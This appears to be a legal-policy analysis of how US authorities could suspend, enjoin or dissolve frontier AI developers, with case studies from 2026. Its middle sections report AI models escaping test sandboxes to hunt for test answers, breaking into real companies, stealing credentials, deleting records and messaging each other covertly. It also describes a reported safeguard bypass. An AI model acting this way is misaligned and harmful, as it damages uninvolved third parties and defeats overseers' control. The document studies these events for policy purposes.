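Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, called the method narrow and the flaws it had uncovered minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same examples, and less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, government researchers who examined the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

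That comparison is the right one because the danger of leaving a model online depends on how much more an attacker can do with it than with tools already available. On this evidence, an attacker using the reported method would have gained almost nothing. The order looks hard to justify if that method was the whole concern.

An official could reasonably have worried about the next method even though the first was harmless. Amazon's report reached the government within three days of the release, which is some evidence that other people would find other methods. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

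This argument is too broad because it applies to every frontier model. Anthropic warned that using the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Perhaps Mythos's unusual hacking skill justified a stricter standard for Fable 5 than for its rivals, but the government would have needed to explain when a model would face the stricter standard, and the export rules did not require that explanation.

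Some observers thought Anthropic had made the government's case for it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". This is a plausible explanation of why officials acted, but a company's marketing is poor evidence of what a particular bypass can do. Safety would also suffer if developers learned to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities.

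### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

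Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new filter mistakenly blocks more of customers' harmless programming requests than the old one did. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover it. If an agreed scale had existed on June 12, the two sides could have argued about a score, and the government would have had a published reason to act or to wait.

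The settlement resembles a deferred prosecution agreement, although no prosecutor had charged Anthropic. The order concerned two models, but it also gave the government a say in how Anthropic handles later ones, which may matter more than the 18 days.

The events of June 12 are fairly strong evidence that officials can act before serious harm occurs, and within hours. But this evidence only covers stopping a model for a short time. Anthropic kept its charter, its staff and its other products, much as Boeing kept selling other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. Nobody learned whether the order would have survived in court, or whether the government would have kept it in place for six months while customers complained and foreign competitors caught up.

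One case is also a poor guide to how often officials will use the power. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six frontier developers and officials had one year to act. If orders arrive independently and at a constant rate, one order in six developer-years gives a 95% confidence interval from one order every 240 developer-years to almost one per developer every year. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the June order is the reason for looking at this year.

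### OpenAI's limited launch and the argument over licensing

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of opening the model to everyone as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI therefore waited about 12 days for clearance, and it has not disclosed any order requiring it to wait.

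The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the two episodes as parts of one licensing system. It argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so White House requests are no longer really voluntary. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries most that officials could abuse the system in secret, for example by naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

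The administration's formal position, as in the June executive order, is that no licensing system exists. The testimony of Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, is difficult to reconcile with this. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to ignore the order's process were now aware of this, S&P Global reported. The program is not very voluntary if developers who stay out may face such restrictions.

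Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected to how it had used its power. On June 12 it argued for a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By June 30 it was calling for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. Its leaked draft bill later described a statutory process in which a court would decide before a model went offline.

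Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, also uses the phrase "de facto licensing regime". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) leaves open whether the order was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability was. He objects that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and used powers that Congress had not designed for AI, without giving Anthropic due process. That would be a serious problem even if the danger was real, and he concludes that Congress should legislate quickly.

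For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "licensing" was literally correct for 18 days, because Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use them. For other developers, the claim is a prediction about what would happen if one refused a request. OpenAI didn't refuse, so the prediction can't be tested on its case, but Kessler's answer makes it quite believable.

However, a frontier developer in the summer of 2026 had no published standard to meet and no obvious place to appeal, so the arrangement arguably fell short of the licensing systems that cover airlines and banks. An airline, for example, can read the standards it must meet and appeal if the FAA revokes its certificate.

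### How judges treated the Pentagon's blacklist

Court rulings on an earlier action against Anthropic are the best available evidence of how judges would treat an order like the one in June.

In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

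| Issue | District court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, with a narrower definition of risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader one |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
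| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was struck by how little evidence the government had (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Its whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Government lawyers had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted, which rested largely on the company's statements to the press.

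Lin also compared what officials said with what they did. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to make an example of a critic.

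Anthropic could have used similar reasoning against the June order, since the same administration was still fighting the company in court. But the government would have had a better answer, because Amazon's report at least concerned something the model could do.

The appeals court in Washington was far more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but reasoned that it could stop Claude from doing what the military needed, because it shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

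Katsas's view of milder remedies should worry developers most. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could stop buying from the company, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. Katsas thought the secretary was entitled to make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude. The judge in the National Rifle Association case took nearly the opposite view, calling dissolution the last option.

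Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The two rulings only partly conflict. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, though the judges clearly disagreed about why the government had acted. Together, the rulings suggest that a developer's chances depend heavily on how broadly Congress wrote the power and on whether there is evidence that officials held a grudge against it.

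They are weaker evidence about orders that stop a model for everyone. The Pentagon was choosing what to use in its own systems, and even Lin agreed that it could pick its suppliers. In June the government stopped Anthropic from serving private customers, and a judge would probably demand a better reason for that. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during an active conflict. Commerce could make a similar argument about cyberattacks.

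Lin temporarily blocked the California designation early in the case, but her final ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. A developer facing an 18-day order would need similar early relief, because a final judgment would come too late to help.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

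## Whether the dissolution test could be met against an AI developer before serious harm

Three weeks after customers got Fable 5 back, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed similar intrusions. No attorney general seems to have asked a court to dissolve any of the four. But these incidents are the best real cases for applying the dissolution test, because the developers' own models caused the damage and have so far done fairly little.

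### What the models did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype left a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says they also got into one account on each of four other online services.

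Around 700 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The agents stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public models, datasets or software, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

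Anthropic then searched its own test records and eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most damaging one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A later Anthropic assessment adds that the model deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped when it identified the target as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

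The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Much less is known about the other two companies. Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed this to a configuration error. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes.

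Nobody has reported an injury from any of these intrusions. OpenAI's was the most serious, and the company had the most warning, so a state would have its strongest case against OpenAI.

### Finding a law that the developer broke

A court will not consider how dangerous a company is until the state has a legal ground for dissolving it, and a ground is hard to find here. The obvious source, California's SB 53, requires developers to report a safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

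SB 53 also penalizes a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But OpenAI's SB 53 framework mostly covers models the company has released to outsiders, according to Not For Private Gain, so an internal test would probably fall outside it.

Computer-crime law looks more promising. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety, told KQED that a foreign state that had deliberately done the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

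A state could answer that OpenAI told its models to hack and is responsible for where they went. OpenAI would reply that it told them to hack a test environment. It is unclear how a judge would rule, but OpenAI's reply gets weaker with each incident. If a developer knows its tests have led to intrusions and runs them again without fixing the problem, it would have difficulty arguing that the next intrusion was an accident.

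Consumer law is another possibility. In an August 3 letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, without naming a particular one. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Any of these investigations might find a violation. But Delaware chartered OpenAI, so Alabama could at most try to end the company's right to do business in Alabama. Delaware's attorney general did not sign the letter.

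The state would have a stronger argument that the company itself committed the wrong. LaPierre was allegedly stealing from the National Rifle Association, whereas the people who ran these tests were doing the job OpenAI paid them to do.

### Whether the harm is public

OpenAI could argue that this was a dispute between two companies and that they have largely settled it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

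The state has a good reply that the injury was public, because OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face in full without making the next company any safer. The victims were also strangers to the developers. Members of the National Rifle Association had at least chosen to join it, but the security company whose systems Mythos 5 entered had nothing to do with Anthropic's test and was not the model's target.

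OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as models get better at hacking. That expectation helps the state show a menace to the public, but it also suggests OpenAI's best defense, which is that the danger comes from an ability every frontier model is acquiring and not from an abuse of OpenAI's charter. Under Finch's test, the state would have to prove such an abuse, and proving danger alone would not be enough.

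### How serious the misconduct was, and whether it continues

OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face "an unprecedented cyber incident". The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over several days, but the known losses are some credentials, some private code and a limited set of internal data. Northern Leasing had taken money from thousands of small businesses before New York dissolved it, and a judge would be very unlikely to find the Hugging Face breach worse than that. The state would have to argue that a near miss can be grave even if the loss is small.

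On persistence, the state has better evidence. Not For Private Gain sets out how many warnings OpenAI had:

- From May 12, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
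- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

One employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". A day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also disclosed that a different model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests and paused training when it found the message board.

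But dissolution requires an ongoing abuse, and in New York fixing the problem may be enough to end a case. The developers reacted quickly once the intrusions became known. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found the first evidence. It later lifted a pause on outside tests after writing new rules for them, and moved 150 engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

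A state could doubt that anyone has fixed the models themselves. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The rate for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was lower but still worrying, at roughly 30%. These results are good evidence that the danger continues, but much weaker evidence that the misconduct does, because reckless behavior by a model in a properly isolated test is not illegal.

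A state also cannot add the four companies' incidents together. Although the industry as a whole has a persistent problem, each developer answers only for its own incidents.

### Whether a milder order would be enough

The 15 attorneys general called the danger "imminent" but did not mention dissolution. They asked OpenAI to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop the hacking tests until it showed that it could run them responsibly. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly argued that Congress could not wait for a worse incident, but it asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure. If officials this alarmed would accept better-run tests, a judge would hardly think it necessary to dissolve the company.

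The state's best response is that OpenAI missed several chances to correct itself, but those were internal warnings. OpenAI has not yet disobeyed a court, and a judge would normally want to see whether it obeys an injunction before ordering anything more drastic.

Even a ban on the tests could backfire, because developers run them to find out what a model can do before releasing it. A developer that had to stop testing might release a model without knowing how well it hacks. A better order would require the developer to isolate its tests and let outsiders verify the isolation.

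On the facts known so far, a dissolution suit against any of the four would almost certainly fail. Either the lack of a clear violation or the availability of milder orders would probably be enough to defeat it.

#### Injunctions against threatened harm

An injunction can stop harm before it happens, so it is the ordinary legal tool closest to what an attorney general worried about future harm would want. But in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court may grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

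The most useful precedent for a state may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company ran a state-permitted hazardous-waste site in Illinois, partly above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground could sink and let chemicals escape, or that the chemicals could react and explode. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, although no such disaster had happened. The majority thought a substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Ryan, concurring, added that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe.

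Ryan's rule is close to multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, which no judge did in the dissolution cases. It was one judge's opinion and binds no one, but it gives an attorney general who fears an unlikely catastrophe a respectable argument. The company in Ryan's case had its permits, so a developer that has broken no AI statute is not necessarily safe from an injunction.

California's unfair competition law also lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair business practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so Bonta could use the law against them without waiting for Delaware to act.

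#### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies destroy their algorithms. In 2021, after accusing the photo app maker Everalbum of misleading users, it required the company to delete the facial recognition models built with their photos. It later reached similar settlements with the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its stores.

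Deletion is a much better remedy than dissolution for a dangerous model because it leaves no weights for a buyer. It would also go further than OpenAI went with its prototype, which the company encrypted and restricted but apparently kept.

However, the FTC's orders are a weak precedent for deleting a model that is merely dangerous. The companies agreed to the orders, which rested on the theory that a company should not profit from data it had collected or used improperly. OpenAI's training data had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC would have to argue that the way OpenAI ran its tests was an unfair practice, which federal law defines partly as one that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers. The word "likely" would let the agency act before consumers were injured. But it would have to explain which consumers were at risk, and why a judge should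 order the deletion of a model that took enormous resources to train when better isolation might be enough.

### OpenAI's charitable parent

Attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than over its rivals because a nonprofit controls it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. A charity can also abandon its purpose without breaking any safety law, and a Delaware court dissolved Decimo Club on similar grounds.

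Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, made this argument in a January 2024 letter asking Bonta to investigate whether to seek the dissolution of OpenAI's nonprofit. Two months earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after pressure from investors and employees. Robert Weissman, the group's president, thought this showed that the for-profit business was in charge, which would mean the nonprofit no longer served its purpose. He cited failure to carry out a nonprofit's purposes and persistent and pervasive mismanagement, both grounds for dissolution in California law. The proceeds of a dissolution would have endowed charities working on AI ethics and safety.

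Neither ground requires anyone to be hurt, so this is probably the closest anyone has come to proposing a preventive dissolution of an AI developer. But the evidence came mostly from a single episode, and Weissman admitted that OpenAI's structure was unclear. California also probably could not have dissolved a Delaware corporation. California can supervise charitable assets held in the state, and The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office was asking OpenAI about its charitable assets by January 2025.

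That April, more than a dozen foundations, nonprofits and labor leaders asked Bonta for a more practical remedy in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wanted him to sue to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring, obtain a full account of the charitable assets, and move those assets to independent charities. They valued the assets at $97.4 billion at least, the amount a group led by Elon Musk had recently bid for control. This would have achieved most of what Weissman wanted without ending a Delaware corporation, because the nonprofit would have lost its only important asset and kept little beyond its legal existence. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

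A few days after the petition, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI. The office did not see how the suit would serve the public, and thought Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for private purposes, according to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer said the office had misunderstood Musk's bid. The office also refused to let Musk sue in the state's name as a relator, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk owned a competing developer, so it is difficult to infer Bonta's view of the allegations from this refusal.

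#### What a breach of the 2025 commitments would allow

In September 2025, Bonta said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that his office would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The next month Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, accepted OpenAI's commitments instead of suing, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the restructuring in court.

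The most important commitment for a dissolution case is that the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions.

Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, gave some evidence against this in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases. In its September audit, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had kept or presumably kept most of its commitments. But it rated OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. It gave the same rating for OpenAI's promise to provide the nonprofit with enough staff and resources.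 It could not tell whether anyone had informed Kolter's committee about the earlier escapes.

Delaware's announcement lists no penalty for a breach. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), however, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Bonta could ask a judge there to make OpenAI keep its promises. His agreement not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and leaving out nothing material, and he reserved all other rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, Bonta could presumably then object, but the restructuring would be very hard to unwind once investors had relied on it.

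The California agreement does not mention dissolution. But OpenAI agreed to put the mission-only rule in the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation, which might give Delaware a ground for dissolution that no AI statute provides. Finch required a breach of the terms on which a company holds its charter. If emails showed that the directors had let the tests resume in July because a pause would delay a profitable release, Jennings could argue that the company had violated its own charter, much as Decimo Club had.

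This is probably the best dissolution argument against any frontier developer, but it has two serious weaknesses. Nobody has published evidence that the directors made that decision at all, let alone for money. Even if they did make it for money, the nonprofit could replace them, which a judge would surely prefer to closing the company.

The argument would not work against Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation without a nonprofit parent. According to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, Delaware law leaves substantial stockholders to enforce such a company's ordinary duty to balance profit against its mission.

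### A 2% yearly chance of $50 billion in damage

The 2026 intrusions were real but caused little damage. A developer could also pose a risk of very large harm that has not happened. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer's evaluations suggest a 2% chance each year that its newest model will carry out a cyberattack causing $50 billion of property damage. The developer has published this result and broken no law. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year.

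This probably counts as a catastrophic risk under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The developer has foreseen the risk, and the possible damage is 50 times the threshold. The risk also seems material, because an expected loss of $1 billion a year would matter to any insurer. (The expected loss matches the threshold only by coincidence, since the threshold applies to the damage from the incident.)

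It is much harder to call the disaster imminent. If the risk stays constant at 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within *t* years is 1 − 0.98^*t*.

| Period | Chance of the disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (a provisional order) | 0.25% | $125 million |
| 1 year | 2% | $1 billion |
| 4 years (the Northern Leasing case, up to the order) | 7.8% | $3.9 billion |
| 10 years | 18% | $9.1 billion |

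The chance of serious harm would take about 34 years to reach 50%. The Commerce Secretary could still win on the literal reading of the bill, which requires only a present *risk*, but would lose if a judge asked whether the damage itself was coming soon. The Secretary would also lose under the phenformin test, which requires serious harm to be substantially likely before the normal process can finish, because even a four-year process would have a 92% chance of ending safely. But waiting four years has an expected cost of $3.9 billion, which a test based only on likelihood doesn't account for.

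A suit to dissolve the developer would fail before the court considered the probability of harm, because the developer has not broken the law or abused its charter, so the danger cannot result from either. If a judge did reach the question of remedies, safeguards that halved the risk would save an expected $500 million a year. If they cost, say, $100 million a year, they would be well worth ordering, and the company would survive.

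The law seems to protect too little against a risk like this one. A developer worth less than $50 billion could not pay for the damage, so the prospect of a later lawsuit would deter it less than it should. But the 2% estimate is much less certain than it looks. If reasonable experts put the figure anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is between $50 million and $5 billion a year. A judge who closed a law-abiding company on such a disputed estimate would repeat much of what went wrong with the International Workers Order.

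### Which facts would change the result

The table adds one fact at a time to the hypothetical.

| Added fact | Is the harm imminent? | Is there a ground for dissolution? | Most likely order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | No | Safeguards, if a statute allows them |
| Developer hides the evaluation | Probably not | Perhaps, if it keeps lying | Fines and an injunction |
| Model repeatedly breaks into other companies | Arguable | Perhaps, if the developer broke a law each time | Injunction and an outside monitor |
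| Developer defies a court order | Probably not | Yes | Contempt, then a receiver, then possibly dissolution |
| Model has begun preparing the attack | Yes | No | Emergency suspension |

Concealment could provide the illegal conduct that would otherwise be missing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that deceived its customers year after year might be running its business in the "persistently fraudulent" way that New York's statute describes. A judge would also have less faith in any remedy that relied on the developer to report honestly. But a single lie would not amount to persistent fraud, and staying silent may be legal. KQED points out that no law requires developers to tell the public about incidents like OpenAI's, so nobody knows how many there have been.

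Repeated intrusions would do more to prove persistence than imminence. Suppose the 2% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a safer model with a yearly risk of 0.5% and a more dangerous one with a risk of 3.5%. If an intrusion is seven times as likely with the dangerous model, one intrusion raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 1/2 to 7/8, and the estimated risk from 2% to about 3.1%. Further intrusions could never raise the estimate above 3.5%, and an official who was unwilling to call a 2% risk imminent might well not call a 3.5% risk imminent either. But a judge who had seen three intrusions after three promises to fix the problem would find it much easier to call the misconduct continuing, provided the developer had broken a law each time.

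Defiance of a court order would help the state's case most. Suppose a court orders the developer to take the model offline and the developer refuses for months. The developer can no longer say that it did not intend to break the law, the violation is obviously continuing, and a milder remedy has failed. The state would then have a far better case for dissolution, even though the probability of the disaster would still be 2% a year.

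A judge would still probably begin with daily fines for contempt, and perhaps jail for executives, before appointing a receiver to take control of the model. Dissolution would become likely only if these measures also failed. If the case took as long as Northern Leasing's, the disaster would have roughly an 8% chance of happening before the court ruled on the charter. An early, enforceable order against the model would therefore probably protect the public more than the eventual judgment against the company.
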